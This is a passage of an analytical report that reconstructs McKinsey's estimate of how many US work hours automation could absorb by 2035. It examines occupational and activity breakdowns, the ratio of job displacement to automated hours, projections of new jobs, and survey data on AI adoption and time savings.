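Some of these would fill thousands of rows, and McKinsey may regard them as commercially valuable. But the technical potential expected in 2035 is only one percentage per scenario, and publishing it would answer the most important question about the estimate. If the potential behind the 55 percent is 65 percent of hours, McKinsey expects employers to be using about 85 percent of what machines can do by then. If it is 90 percent, employers would need to use only about 61 percent, but machines would have to become able to do most of the work that they could not do in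 2024.

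## Which activities and occupations supply the hours

McKinsey estimates that by 2035 automation could take on about 80 percent of work hours in office and administrative support, but apparently only about a quarter of health professionals' hours. How much each group adds to the national total depends on both this percentage and the group's size.

### Five of the 22 occupational groups

The office figure is the most reliable. Catlin gave it in October 2026, and Estrada repeated it a day later as "roughly 80%". Four more figures come from press coverage of the September report: 70 percent in technology and analytics, 68 percent in retail and sales, 28 percent in public safety and 26 percent among health professionals. These are second-hand, so anything calculated from them is provisional.

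The office figure, like the national one, is probably an estimate of adoption, although Estrada's phrase "potentially automated by 2035" could mean technical potential.

If the base estimate of 80 percent adoption is the average of an early and a late scenario, as in McKinsey's earlier reports, the late one must be at least 60 percent, because the early one can't exceed 100. On the slow adoption curve used earlier to illustrate the 2017 model, employers take about 18 years to reach 60 percent, so they would have had to start around 2017 to get there by 2035. That is plausible for much office work, since companies were buying software for invoices, payroll and scheduling long before ChatGPT. Alternatively, McKinsey may now use a late scenario with faster adoption.

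The 68 percent for retail and sales is higher than the share of account executives' work that current machines could do, which Yee and colleagues put at 52 percent. Account executives sell to business clients. The group also includes cashiers, whose work is easier to automate, but part of the 68 percent probably also depends on machines better than today's.

### From percentages to hours

A group's contribution to the national figure is

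contribution = share of the group's hours automated × the group's employment ÷ total employment.

For office and administrative support, which employs about 19 million of the 161 million workers in the November 2025 report, this gives

0.80 × 19 ÷ 161 ≈ 9.4 percent of all US work hours.

The next table does the same for all five groups, using rounded employment figures based on Bureau of Labor Statistics data. The weighting is this report's own calculation, not McKinsey's.

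| Occupational group | Share of hours automated by 2035 | Workers (millions) | Automated hours, as full-time workers (millions) | Contribution to the national total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 80% | 19 | 15.2 | 9.4 points |
| Retail and sales | 68% | 14 | 9.5 | 5.9 points |
| Technology and analytics | 70% | 6 | 4.2 | 2.6 points |
| Health professionals | 26% | 10 | 2.6 | 1.6 points |
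| Public safety | 28% | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 points |
| Five groups together | 62% | 52.5 | 32.5 | 20.2 points |

Automation could absorb a slightly smaller share of work hours in retail and sales than in technology, but retail and sales accounts for more than twice as many automatable hours because it employs more than twice as many people. Health professionals account for well over half as many automatable hours as technology workers, even though automation could absorb a much smaller share of their week.

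The fourth column converts hours into full-time workers to make them easier to picture. It does not count jobs lost.

Ramírez and colleagues simplify the bureau's labels, so the categories may not match exactly. The table uses the bureau's computer and mathematical occupations for "technology and analytics" and its protective service occupations for "public safety." If McKinsey moved some analysts from business and finance to technology, for example, the technology row would be too low.

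Part-time work is another source of error. Yee and colleagues describe their 161 million as full-time equivalents, but that is also roughly the number of Americans who had a job of any kind in 2024. The figures may therefore count some part-time workers as full-time, which would inflate retail's contribution most. If people in retail and sales work 10 percent fewer hours than average, the group's contribution falls from 5.9 to 5.3 points but still ranks second.

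### What the other 17 groups must supply

If the national total is about 55 percent, automation takes on hours equal to those of 89 million full-time workers. The five groups in the table supply 32.5 million, or a little over a third. The remaining 56 million have to come from the other 17 groups, which employ about 108.5 million people, so automation must take over an average of

56 ÷ 108.5 ≈ 52 percent

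of their hours. With a national total anywhere between 51 and 58 percent, the average lies between 46 and 56 percent.

Office work is therefore the most exposed large group, but most of the headline figure comes from other work. If automation took over none of the office hours, the national total would still be about 45 percent.

The calculation also shows that manual work has to supply a good part of the total. Yee and colleagues list nine groups, with about 60 million workers, in which employers hardly ever ask for AI skills. They include construction, transportation, production, food service and cleaning, and all but one or two are largely manual. Without public safety, which is already in the table, the remaining eight groups have about 56.5 million workers. The other nine of the 17 groups, which include management, business and finance, education and law, employ about 52 million.

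If automation took over 80 percent of the hours in all nine of those groups, as in office work, that would supply about 42 million. The mostly manual groups would still have to supply 14 or 15 million, about a quarter of their hours. At a more realistic 60 percent for the first nine, the mostly manual groups would have to reach 44 percent. Some of those hours are paperwork that software could do, such as builders' estimates and truck drivers' logs. Even so, it is hard to reach "more than half" without machines doing a great deal of physical work within nine years.

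EconoTimes reports that the need for capital and infrastructure may hold back robots more than software. If the mostly manual groups reached only 25 percent instead of 44, the national total would fall from about 55 to about 48 percent.

The size of the manual groups also affects the ranking. Transportation and food service each employ nearly 14 million people, so automating just 31 percent of either group's hours would move it above technology. For management, which employs about 12 million, the figure is about 35 percent. Technology ranks third among the five groups in the table but probably much lower among all 22.

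### Seven types of activity in 2017

In its earlier reports, McKinsey also sorted work by what people are doing, whatever their occupation. *A future that works* (2017) used seven types. Two are collecting data and processing data. Another two are predictable physical work, done in a stable setting, such as packing boxes on a production line, and unpredictable physical work, done where the surroundings keep changing, such as repairing a roof. The other three are applying expertise, dealing with people (such as customers, patients and suppliers), and managing and developing staff.

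| Type of activity | Share of US work time | Share of it machines could do | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable physical work | 18% | 81% | 14.6 points |
| Processing data | 16% | 69% | 11.0 points |
| Collecting data | 17% | 64% | 10.9 points |
| Dealing with people | 16% | 20% | 3.2 points |
| Unpredictable physical work | 12% | 26% | 3.1 points |
| Applying expertise | 14% | 18% | 2.5 points |
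| Managing | 7% | 9% | 0.6 points |
| All work | 100% | 46% | 46 points |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the other two, and together they add up to the 46 percent that McKinsey published for the United States. Predictable physical work and the two kinds of data work took up about half of working time but accounted for nearly four-fifths of the automatable hours.

In 2017 the typical automatable hour was routine work in a factory, kitchen or back office. Applying expertise, managing and dealing with people took up 37 percent of work time but accounted for only about 6 of the 46 percentage points of work time that could be automated.

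### How generative AI changed the order

In 2023, McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* compared the technical potential of each type with and without the new technology. These are midpoint estimates for the world, rounded to whole numbers:

| Type of activity | Without generative AI | With generative AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying expertise | 25% | 59% | 34 points |
| Managing | 16% | 49% | 33 points |
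| Processing data | 73% | 91% | 18 points |
| Dealing with people | 29% | 45% | 16 points |
| Collecting data | 69% | 79% | 10 points |
| Predictable physical work | 73% | 73% | about 0 |
| Unpredictable physical work | 46% | 46% | about 0 |

Only the comparison within the second table, from 2023, isolates the effect of generative AI. Differences between the two tables also reflect their scope, since the first covers the United States and technology demonstrated by 2017, and the second covers the world at the midpoint of two scenarios. For example, unpredictable physical work is at 26 percent in the first table and 46 percent in the second even without generative AI, while predictable physical work is lower in the second.

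The estimated automation potential of expert work rose most because machines' limited language and reasoning abilities had kept it low. Reviewing a contract or writing up a diagnosis requires understanding language, reasoning and producing clear text, but almost no physical work, so many such activities became automatable at once when the experts raised their ratings of machines' abilities in these areas.

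Office work gained fewer points because much of it was already automatable. Older software could process an invoice if every field was in the expected place, but unlike generative AI, it couldn't handle an email from a customer explaining why half the bill was wrong. Data processing gained the most as a share of the hours left to automate. Generative AI made about two-thirds of those hours automatable (18 of 27 points), compared with 45 percent for expertise.

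The increase for management is the most doubtful of the large ones. Managers handle many reports and schedules that a machine could draft, but they also decide whom to promote and tell people when their work isn't good enough. The estimate depends on how McKinsey divided managers' time between these two kinds of work, and O*NET's frequency ratings aren't enough to determine that split.

The estimated potential to automate physical work barely changed because generative AI did not supply the capabilities that robots lacked. A robot that can interpret the instruction "tighten the valve behind the boiler" still has to reach the valve, sense whether it is turning and avoid breaking it.

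Roboticists had noticed this pattern by the 1980s, when Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The difference has since widened because developers could train language models on a vast stock of existing text, while nobody had recorded the forces and movements of human hands at work on a similar scale.

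Robots also have practical problems that software doesn't. Yee and colleagues mention the motors that move a robot's joints, its range of movement and the need to coordinate sensing with motion. A robot that works near people must avoid hitting them even when it malfunctions, and developers need clear safety rules before they can sell it widely. A robot's mistake may injure someone before anyone can correct it, whereas a person can fix a chatbot's draft before anyone acts on it.

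### What the later reports add

The November 2025 report replaced the seven types with a simpler division between physical and nonphysical work. Nonphysical work that needs no social or emotional capabilities, such as reasoning and processing information, accounts for about 42 percent of US work hours and about 40 percent of wages, so this highly automatable work pays close to the average.

About 40 percent of US workers, including drivers, cooks, construction workers and healthcare aides, spend more than half their working hours on physical tasks. Their work would change much less if software were the only technology to improve.

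Yee and colleagues also built a Skill Change Index, which measures how far automation could affect each skill by 2030, weighted by the time people spend using it. Digital and information-processing skills are the most exposed, and assisting and caring the least. Accounting and coding are near the top, while negotiation and coaching are near the bottom. This order is roughly the same as in the 2023 table, as expected, since the ratings of machines come from the same line of research.

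Job advertisements provide some evidence that doesn't depend on those ratings. Between 2023 and 2025, employers mentioned research, writing and simple mathematics in fewer kinds of job, and mentioned quality assurance, process improvement and teaching in more. But the advertisements don't measure automated hours, since an employer may stop mentioning writing because a machine does it or because the employer expects every applicant to have help with it.

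According to the McKinsey Global Institute's 2024 research on Europe, office, sales and food-service jobs all involve a high share of repetitive tasks, data collection and basic data processing, which helps explain why they keep appearing together in these estimates. A fast-food worker who takes an order, for example, is collecting data, and an ordering screen can do the same.

According to Gioino, McKinsey's November 2026 follow-up study found that automation is most likely to replace people in tasks that are standardized, easy to check and low-stakes. A routine billing question meets all three conditions, but adjusting a patient's medication dose does not, even if a machine could calculate the dose correctly. None of the 18 capabilities measures how serious a mistake would be, so automation can affect workers very differently in two activities with the same technical score.

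### An administrative assistant's week

Catlin describes administrative assistants as people who plan, schedule, coordinate operations, document decisions and manage stakeholders. Most of that is information work they can do at a desk, which helps explain why the group as a whole reaches 80 percent. The next table shows how a 40-hour week might produce that figure, using activities typical of the occupation but invented hours.

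| Administrative assistant's activity | Type | Hours a week | Automated by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing letters, reports and minutes | processing data | 11 | 10 |
| Filing and updating records | collecting and processing data | 9 | 8 |
| Arranging meetings and travel | processing data | 8 | 7 |
| Answering routine calls and emails | dealing with people | 6 | 5 |
| Receiving visitors and settling conflicting requests | dealing with people | 3 | 1 |
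| Handling mail, supplies and meeting rooms | physical work | 3 | 1 |
| Total | | 40 | 32 |

Documents, records and scheduling account for 25 of the 32 automated hours. The last column is an average across all employers. On average, 10 of an assistant's 11 weekly hours of writing are automated, but some employers may have automated all of them and others very few.

Dealing with people appears twice because the label covers very different activities. Telling a caller when the office opens requires understanding language. Settling a dispute between two directors who want the same room also requires the assistant to judge how annoyed they are and what each will accept. By 2035, machines may do most of the work of answering routine questions but little of the work of settling disputes.

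### A nurse's week

Nurses also keep records and answer questions, but they spend much more of their time on work that requires hands, judgment and attention to how a patient feels. In this second invented week, the total is close to the 26 percent reported for health professionals:

| Nurse's activity | Type | Hours a week | Automated by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving medicines, dressing wounds and moving patients | unpredictable physical work | 12 | 0.5 |
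| Recording care and updating charts | processing data | 8 | 6 |
| Explaining treatment and reassuring families | dealing with people | 6 | 0.5 |
| Checking vital signs and test results | collecting data | 5 | 2 |
| Judging changes in a patient's condition | applying expertise | 5 | 1 |
| Coordinating with doctors and supervising aides | managing | 4 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 40 | 10.5 |

Charting and patient checks take up a third of the nurse's week but account for about three-quarters of the automated hours. Software could draft notes from bedside conversations, and sensors could record a pulse continuously, but someone would still have to notice when a patient who says she is fine has gone pale.

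Hands-on care is the largest block of the nurse's week, at 12 hours, and the hardest to automate, because wounds vary in location and patients move. If robots could take over half of those hours, the automated share of the week would rise by about 14 percentage points, compared with only five from automating all the remaining charting.

The row for judging a patient's condition is the least certain, because AI already does well on many medical reasoning problems. But a hospital could use a program to warn of an infection and still have a nurse examine the patient before anyone acts on the warning. The program may improve the decision without replacing many of the nurse's hours.

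The United States has about 3.3 million registered nurses and about 1.7 million secretaries and administrative assistants, not counting those in executive, legal and medical offices. If each occupation matches the average for its group, automation would take on the hours of about 1.4 million full-time assistants and 0.9 million full-time nurses. The share of hours automated is three times as high for assistants as for nurses, but the number of hours is only about one and a half times as high.

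## From automated hours to jobs lost and gained

In McKinsey's base estimate, automation takes over more than half of current work hours by 2035 but reduces labor demand by only about 21 percent. Ramírez and colleagues equate this reduction to roughly 36 million jobs, and they expect growth elsewhere to create demand for more than 40 million.

### About two-fifths of the automated hours

If automation absorbs more than 50 percent of hours and labor demand falls by 21 percent, employers stop needing people for less than

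21 ÷ 50 = 42 percent

of the automated hours. With 55 percent of hours automated, the ratio is about 38 percent. "About two-fifths" is a derived figure, since McKinsey has published no national ratio. The 55 percent was itself calculated from the displacement shares in the November 2026 follow-up study, so it can't confirm them. The 42 percent ceiling is a more independent check, and the follow-up's shares for the four racial groups, 36 to 41 percent, all fall just below it.

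Ramírez and colleagues explain in their summary that automating work "does not translate directly into job losses", but give no formula for the conversion. The follow-up's split between displacement and augmentation is the nearest thing to a rule. In the notation used for the adoption model, let D(o,a) be the displaced share of an activity's automated hours. The fall in labor demand by year t is then

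L(t) = Σ [H(o,a) × F(t − T(o,a)) × D(o,a)] ÷ Σ H(o,a).

This is a reconstruction, but it shows how much the job estimate depends on D. McKinsey's December 2017 projections in effect set D at 1 for every activity. Under that assumption, automating 55 percent of hours would reduce demand for labor by the equivalent of about 94 million jobs instead of 36 million.

The displaced share is higher for standardized, low-stakes tasks, while EconoTimes reports that high-stakes work requiring judgment is more likely to be augmented. These criteria are sensible, but someone still has to decide how many of an activity's hours they apply to. That decision is separate from the ratings of what machines can do, and it affects the number of jobs more than most of those ratings do.

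### Where the other hours go

People can spend the time that automation frees on work that employers previously left undone, or on tasks that the machines create. Estrada mentions checking AI-generated work, making sure that people use AI responsibly and redesigning workflows. Estrada adds that in management and law, AI is more likely to help people than to replace them outright.

A third possibility is that cheaper output sells more. Suppose a translation agency charges $400 for a long document that takes 10 hours of work at $40 an hour. Software that costs $40 per document takes over 5.5 of those hours, so the agency can now charge $220. If customers keep spending the same total, they order about 82 percent more documents. The agency then needs 8.2 hours of human work for every 10 it needed before, a fall of 18 percent, even though software does 55 percent of the work people used to do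 on each document.

By contrast, a tax preparation firm's need for labor could fall by nearly the full 55 percent. Most people file one return a year whatever it costs, so a lower price brings in few extra orders.

Ramírez and colleagues use the history of the spreadsheet to support their view. From the late 1970s, electronic spreadsheets did in seconds what had taken an accounting clerk a day. Clerical jobs built on manual calculation disappeared, but accountants remained because faster calculation made their judgment more valuable. The example supports the claim that automation can raise demand for related work. But accountants gained while clerks lost, and one successful case can't show what the average ratio will be across the economy.

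The next table shows the effect of other ratios, assuming that automation absorbs 55 percent of hours in an economy with 170 million jobs.

| Share of automated hours displaced | Fall in labor demand | Equivalent jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 19 million |
| 38% | 21% | 36 million |
| 60% | 33% | 56 million |
| 100% | 55% | 94 million |

The ratio could well rise over time. Some of the augmented hours depend on people checking what machines produce, and machines can learn to do that too. As AI systems become more reliable, employers may stop assigning people to tasks that now seem too risky to leave to software. While business is good, employers may also keep staff whose time has been freed, then dismiss them in the next recession. But companies that find profitable uses for the freed time will have a reason to keep people or even hire more.

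### The 41 million new jobs

Press reports usually put the new demand at about 41 million jobs. According to accounts of the September report, around 18 million of these would come from rising living standards, 8 million from aging and up to 2 million from occupations that don't exist yet. If these categories don't overlap, about 13 million remain. These presumably include the jobs Ramírez and colleagues expect from the AI boom and infrastructure modernization, such as building data centers.

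Aging is the most predictable source of new jobs. The people who will be over 75 in 2035 are already over 65, and older people need more care. The 18 million jobs from rising living standards are less certain. Households spend more on things such as healthcare, travel and home improvement when their incomes rise, but this will create as many jobs as expected only if incomes rise widely. If most of the gains from automation go to a small number of shareholders, who save much of the money, demand for labor will grow more slowly.

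The estimate assumes up to 2 million jobs in new occupations. That is only about 5 percent of the total, so the estimate doesn't depend much on jobs that nobody can yet describe.

About 8 million of the new jobs come from the aging of the population, which would create demand for nurses and home health aides even without AI. Without those jobs, new demand would be about 33 million, less than the 36 million that automation removes. Some headlines still credit AI with all the new jobs, including "AI will create more jobs than it kills", on Gioino's October article, and a similar one on Catlin's commentary with Kutcher.

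### Is the net gain a finding?

The difference between 41 million and 36 million is 5 million jobs, or growth of about 3 percent over the decade. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that US employment will rise from 170.0 million in 2024 to 175.2 million in 2034, an increase of 5.2 million, or 3.1 percent.

This close match suggests that McKinsey based its total on the bureau's projections. Other figures are also consistent with this. The 36 million jobs are 21 percent of current work, and the 11 million workers who may have to change occupation are about 7 percent of employees. Allowing for rounding, both percentages are correct for any base between about 165 and 177 million jobs, which includes the bureau's 170 million. The follow-up study's projected growth in work hours for four racial groups averages about 3 percent when weighted by the groups' approximate sizes. None of this proves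 that McKinsey did so, because a separate calculation could have produced the same total.

With an anchor, the new demand follows from the other numbers:

new demand = projected change in total employment + jobs displaced by automation.

Adding the net gain of 5 million jobs to the 36 million displaced gives new demand of 41 million. If McKinsey calculated new demand this way, an estimate of 46 million displaced jobs would have produced new demand of 51 million and the same net gain of 5 million. The sources of growth would affect which occupations expand, but not whether total employment grows. The increase in US jobs by 2035 would then be an assumption of the model, so it couldn't be evidence that AI creates more work than it destroys.

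The bureau's total doesn't test that question either. Its projections start from population and the share of people who want to work, and assume full employment in the final year. This is a reasonable way to project which occupations will grow in normal times, but it assumes that automation won't leave many people without work.

The assumption also has consequences for economic growth. If today's output needs only 79 percent of today's hours, and people nevertheless work 3 percent more hours, output has to rise by about

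1.03 ÷ 0.79 − 1 ≈ 30 percent

in ten years, or 2.7 percent a year. The US economy has grown by a little over 2 percent a year since 2000. Faster growth is plausible if AI raises productivity as much as McKinsey expects, but customers also have to buy the extra output. If they don't, displacement will exceed new demand.

Even if the total number of jobs doesn't fall, workers may not be available where employers need them. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, expects workers to be relatively plentiful in some sectors and shortages to worsen in others. It thinks AI will change work most in industries that are not short of labor.

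Ramírez and colleagues also expect worker shortages, because the country is likely to have more jobs available in 2035 but fewer workers as the population ages. Some of the 41 million jobs may therefore stay vacant. McKinsey was more cautious about timing in 2023, when Fortune (2023) reported that the firm's research could not "definitively rule out job losses, at least in the short term".

### From 36 million jobs to 11 million workers

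An occupation can lose hours to machines and still employ more people if demand for its work grows fast enough. McKinsey therefore counts job transitions only in occupations where job losses exceed gains. *Generative AI and the future of work in America* defined these transitions as jobs in "net declining occupations", and the 2026 figures fit the same definition.

The invented town in the next table has 170 jobs, one for every million in the United States, and its totals match McKinsey's.

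| Occupation | Jobs now | Displaced by automation | New demand | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing clerks | 30 | 14 | 3 | −11 |
| Accountants | 60 | 16 | 18 | +2 |
| Nurses | 80 | 6 | 20 | +14 |
| Total | 170 | 36 | 41 | +5 |

Only the filing clerks' occupation shrinks, so 11 people may have to change occupations. In the other 25 cases, new demand within the same occupation replaces the displaced job. Nationally, about 25 million workers can stay in their occupations for this reason. The other 16 million new jobs are the net growth of the expanding occupations, which is enough for the 11 million workers who may have to change occupations, plus 5 million more jobs.

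The number of transitions depends on how finely the model divides occupations. If the town's statistics combined clerks and accountants into "financial staff", that occupation would lose 30 jobs and gain 21, and transitions would fall from 11 to 9 without any change in the economy. McKinsey counts by specific occupation because, as it noted in 2023, some occupations may shrink even within categories that grow overall.

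Many people in shrinking occupations will retire or leave for other reasons over ten years, so the 11 million are not a forecast of layoffs. The 25 million aren't necessarily safe, because a new vacancy in Texas doesn't help an accountant who loses her job in Ohio unless she can move. People who keep their occupation may also find it much changed, since Ramírez and colleagues estimate that new tasks could take up more than 15 percent of working time for over 70 percent of workers.

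McKinsey's 2023 research projected that automation could take over about 30 percent of work hours by 2030 and that 12 million people would need to change occupation between 2022 and 2030, or 1.5 million a year. The 2026 estimate has a much larger share of hours automated but only 11 million moves in ten years, or 1.1 million a year. The number of moves therefore depends at least as much on the displaced share and on where new demand appears as on the number of automated hours. Uncertainty about the displaced share and new demand is one reason the range runs from 6 million to 16 million.

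### Who the 770,000 are

Catlin's figure of roughly 770,000 workers a year covers people who would have to move from one occupational group to another, such as a cashier who becomes a nursing assistant. Estrada misdescribes them as workers who "may need to change occupations". That broader group would also include a payroll clerk who becomes a customer service representative, even though both jobs are in office and administrative support.

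At 770,000 a year, 7.7 million people would leave their group over ten years, or 70 percent of the 11 million. The other 3.3 million or so would change occupation within their group. Catlin is therefore correct that "many" will stay within the group they know, and Gioino is correct that "most" will have to leave it.

Catlin also says the 770,000 is 3.6 times the historical rate, which implies a past average of about 214,000 a year. Several million Americans change occupation in an ordinary year, and many of them move between broad groups, so 214,000 is too low to include everyone who makes such a move. It is more likely a net figure, in which a cook who becomes a driver cancels out a driver who becomes a cook. If so, net movement between groups would have to be 3.6 times as fast as before, but the number of people changing careers would not rise 3.6-fold.

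The pace has a recent precedent. Gioino reports that about 788,000 workers a year made similar moves between 2019 and 2022, without lasting damage. But that surge was short, and for part of it employers were badly short of staff and raised pay. Keeping up nearly the same pace for ten years would be harder, especially for workers who need new credentials first.

### The November follow-up: race and place

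The McKinsey Institute for Economic Mobility's November 2026 study covers about 900 occupations and compares labor demand in 2025 and 2035. Its projections for each racial group assume that the group keeps its present share of every occupation. They can't show whether an employer who cuts two of ten dispatchers would be more likely to dismiss Black dispatchers, or whether workers will move into better jobs before 2035.

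Automation absorbs a similar share of hours for all the racial groups, but more of those hours are displaced for Black and Latino workers. If the automated share is 55 percent for everyone, displacement comes to about 22 or 23 percent of all hours for Black and Latino workers and about 20 percent for White and Asian workers. Gioino reports that Black and Latino workers are about 20 percent more likely than White workers to need a new occupation.

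The two results are compatible because new demand offsets most of the displacement. With a national average of 7 percent, a 20 percent higher risk means roughly 8 in 100 Black and Latino workers would need a new occupation, compared with 6 to 7 in 100 White workers. That gap of one or two percentage points is large relative to 7 percent but small relative to 21 percent.

Total hours are also expected to grow at different rates across the groups by 2035: 1.4 percent for Latino workers, 2.1 percent for Black workers, 3.4 percent for White workers and 5.8 percent for Asian workers. These figures come from the same projections as the national total. If McKinsey did anchor that total, a weaker economy could turn the lowest of them negative.

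Some of the largest effects are in small occupations. EconoTimes reports that demand for postal mail sorters and processors could fall by more than half, and that Black workers hold 37 percent of those jobs, about three times their share of the workforce. But the occupation employs just over 100,000 people, and the decline in letter mail would shrink it even without better machines. Hand packers and packagers, 43 percent of whom are Latino, are a much larger group.

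Rural workers spend 34 percent of their hours on physical tasks, compared with 28 percent for urban workers, and they hold 28 percent of postal mail carrier and dishwasher jobs. But Duwain Pinder, a McKinsey partner, told Gioino that displacement "doesn't vary significantly between cognitive and physical work". Displacement depends more on whether the task is standardized and easy to check, as sorting letters is.

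Pay makes a far bigger difference than race in these projections. People on lower wages are 7.6 times as likely to have to change occupation as those on higher wages, according to Gioino. Ramírez and colleagues find that more than 70 percent of declining employment could be in the bottom two-fifths of the pay scale, while about 60 percent of growing employment could be in the top two-fifths.

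## October to December 2026: the estimate against measured adoption and other forecasts

An adoption curve that reaches McKinsey's estimate in 2035 also implies a level for 2026. With the inputs that reproduced the headline figure in the reconstruction, machines would have taken over about 11 percent of work hours by 2026 in the early scenario and 2 percent in the late one, with a midpoint of about 7 percent. The inputs are illustrative, but the results help in judging what surveys have found.

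### Businesses that use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks about AI, to 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million. Each business therefore answers once every twelve weeks, as the software developer Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. A business counts as a user if it used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the bureau's results from the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share rising from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 25.0 percent at the start of November 2026.

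Comparisons over longer periods are harder because the bureau has changed the question twice. Until November 2025, it asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. By that measure, the economist Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment*, use grew from 3.7 percent of businesses in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. The share jumped to about 18 percent when the bureau broadened the question. In October 2026, because of an executive order, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI". The share was 24.6 percent in the last survey with the old name and 24.2 percent in the first with the new one, so the change seems to have made little difference.

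The survey gives a five-person shop the same weight as a large company, and large companies use AI more. In Willison's averages, 40.7 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24 percent of those with fewer than 50. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18 percent of firms using AI in the winter of 2025–26 employed 32 percent of workers. That 32 percent includes everyone at a company where anyone uses AI, so it is not a share of work hours.

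Other measures of business adoption are much higher. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9 percent of the US businesses in the payments company Ramp's sample paid for an AI product in September 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) appears to cite the same result but describes it as more than half of "all businesses", although Ramp's data cover only its own sample. In McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, nearly nine in ten reported regular AI use somewhere in their organization, but more than a third of them worked for organizations with over $1 billion in revenue.

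### Hours worked with AI and hours saved

The Real-Time Population Survey is a closer match to McKinsey's measure. This national online survey collects data every quarter on generative AI use among employed adults aged 18 to 64. The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that by the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of these workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week, up from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024. Generative AI assisted with 6.3 percent of all work hours and saved 2.2 percent.

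Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, measure the savings by asking users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without generative AI. If an analyst spends an hour with a chatbot on a summary that would otherwise take 90 minutes, the survey records one assisted hour and half an hour saved. Only the saved half hour resembles automated time, because the analyst was still working during the assisted hour.

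The survey's estimate of hours saved can still miss a good deal of automation. It covers only generative AI, so it leaves out robots and older software. It also relies on workers to report the savings, so it misses cases where no worker is involved, such as a phone system that answers customers by itself. The survey probably also overstates some savings, since people may overestimate how long a task would have taken them without AI.

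A second survey points to larger savings. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, report on 20,275 workers who answered an online survey by Northeastern University in the summer of 2026. A third said that AI saved them at least an hour a week, and 9 percent said that it saved them eight hours or more. If everyone in the second group saved exactly eight hours, and the other 24 percent exactly one, the average over all workers would be

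0.09 × 8 + 0.24 × 1 = 0.96 hours a week,

or 2.4 percent of a 40-hour week. This is the lowest total that fits the answers. With averages of 12 hours and three hours instead, the total would be 4.5 percent. The Real-Time Population Survey may record less because its highest answer is "more than 4" hours, which groups someone who saves five hours with someone who saves 15.

The two surveys together suggest that AI was saving between 2 and 5 percent of US work hours in mid-2026. The lower end is close to the late scenario in the reconstruction, and even the upper end is below the midpoint of 7 percent. Robots and ordinary software installed since 2023 could account for some of the gap, but nobody has measured their contribution in hours.

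### The growth needed to reach half of work hours

If the share of hours saved grew by the same percentage every year from 2.17 percent in mid-2026 to 50 percent in mid-2035, the rate would have to be

(50 ÷ 2.17)^(1/9) − 1 ≈ 42 percent a year.

| Measure used as the starting point | Level in mid-2026 | Yearly growth needed | Recent yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours saved, Real-Time Population Survey | 2.17% | 42% | 20% in the latest year, 33% since late 2024 |
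| Hours saved, high reading of the Northeastern survey | 5% | 29% | unknown |
| Hours assisted, Real-Time Population Survey | 6.3% | 26% | roughly 30% since 2024 |

If hours saved kept growing at 20 percent a year, they would reach about 11 percent of work hours by 2035, or just under 30 percent if they grew at 33 percent a year. Both results are well below half, though the quarterly figures are too noisy for either growth rate to be a good forecast. Assisted hours are growing fast enough to reach half of work hours by 2035, but people are still working those hours.

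Constant growth is also an easier test than McKinsey's S-curve, which needs faster growth at the start. On a simple logistic curve that levels off at 70 percent of work hours, the share of hours saved would need to grow by nearly 60 percent in the first year to reach half of work hours by 2035.

McKinsey's estimate that about 27 percent of work hours could be automated by 2030 can be tested sooner. To reach that level from 2.17 percent in mid-2026, the share of hours saved would have to grow by about 88 percent a year for four years. From 5 percent, it would have to grow by about 52 percent a year. Growth could speed up that much if companies moved from giving employees chatbots to letting agents run whole processes, but surveys through mid-2026 don't show it.

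### Data from an AI developer

Massenkoff and McCrory, two economists at Anthropic, matched conversations with Claude, the company's AI model, to the tasks in O*NET. They treated a task as covered once they saw enough work-related use of Claude for it. A task counted fully if Claude performed it automatically and half if Claude assisted a person. They then averaged the scores for each occupation, weighting each task by the time it takes.

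By this measure, Claude covered 33 percent of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, although language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of it. Coverage was 75 percent for computer programmers and zero for about 30 percent of all workers, including cooks and dishwashers.

Coverage doesn't measure the share of hours automated. Once enough people use Claude to write database queries, the whole task counts as covered, even if most workers still write their own. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that this is typical. The paper calls adoption "widespread but shallow" because people use generative AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of the workers do. It also found that studies of chat logs tend to assign too many conversations to generic activities that many occupations share. On the other hand,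 Claude's logs leave out everything people do with competing products.

The latest edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, from June 2026, includes a survey of about 9,700 regular Claude users. More than a third expected AI to be capable of most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Anthropic (2026) cautions that the sample doesn't represent the general population. About 30 percent of respondents had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of US workers. The question was also about what AI could do, so the answers are closer to technical potential than to adoption.

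Anthropic, which has strong reasons to adopt AI quickly, shows how far adoption can go. By August 2026, its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). That is 86 percent of the combined hours, but the figure isn't directly comparable with McKinsey's estimate. McKinsey counts only hours that people now work, while agents can run for many hours on tasks that nobody would have paid a person to do. Wilmers and colleagues also found that reading the agents' output was a new bottleneck. Even nontechnical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

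### Employment so far

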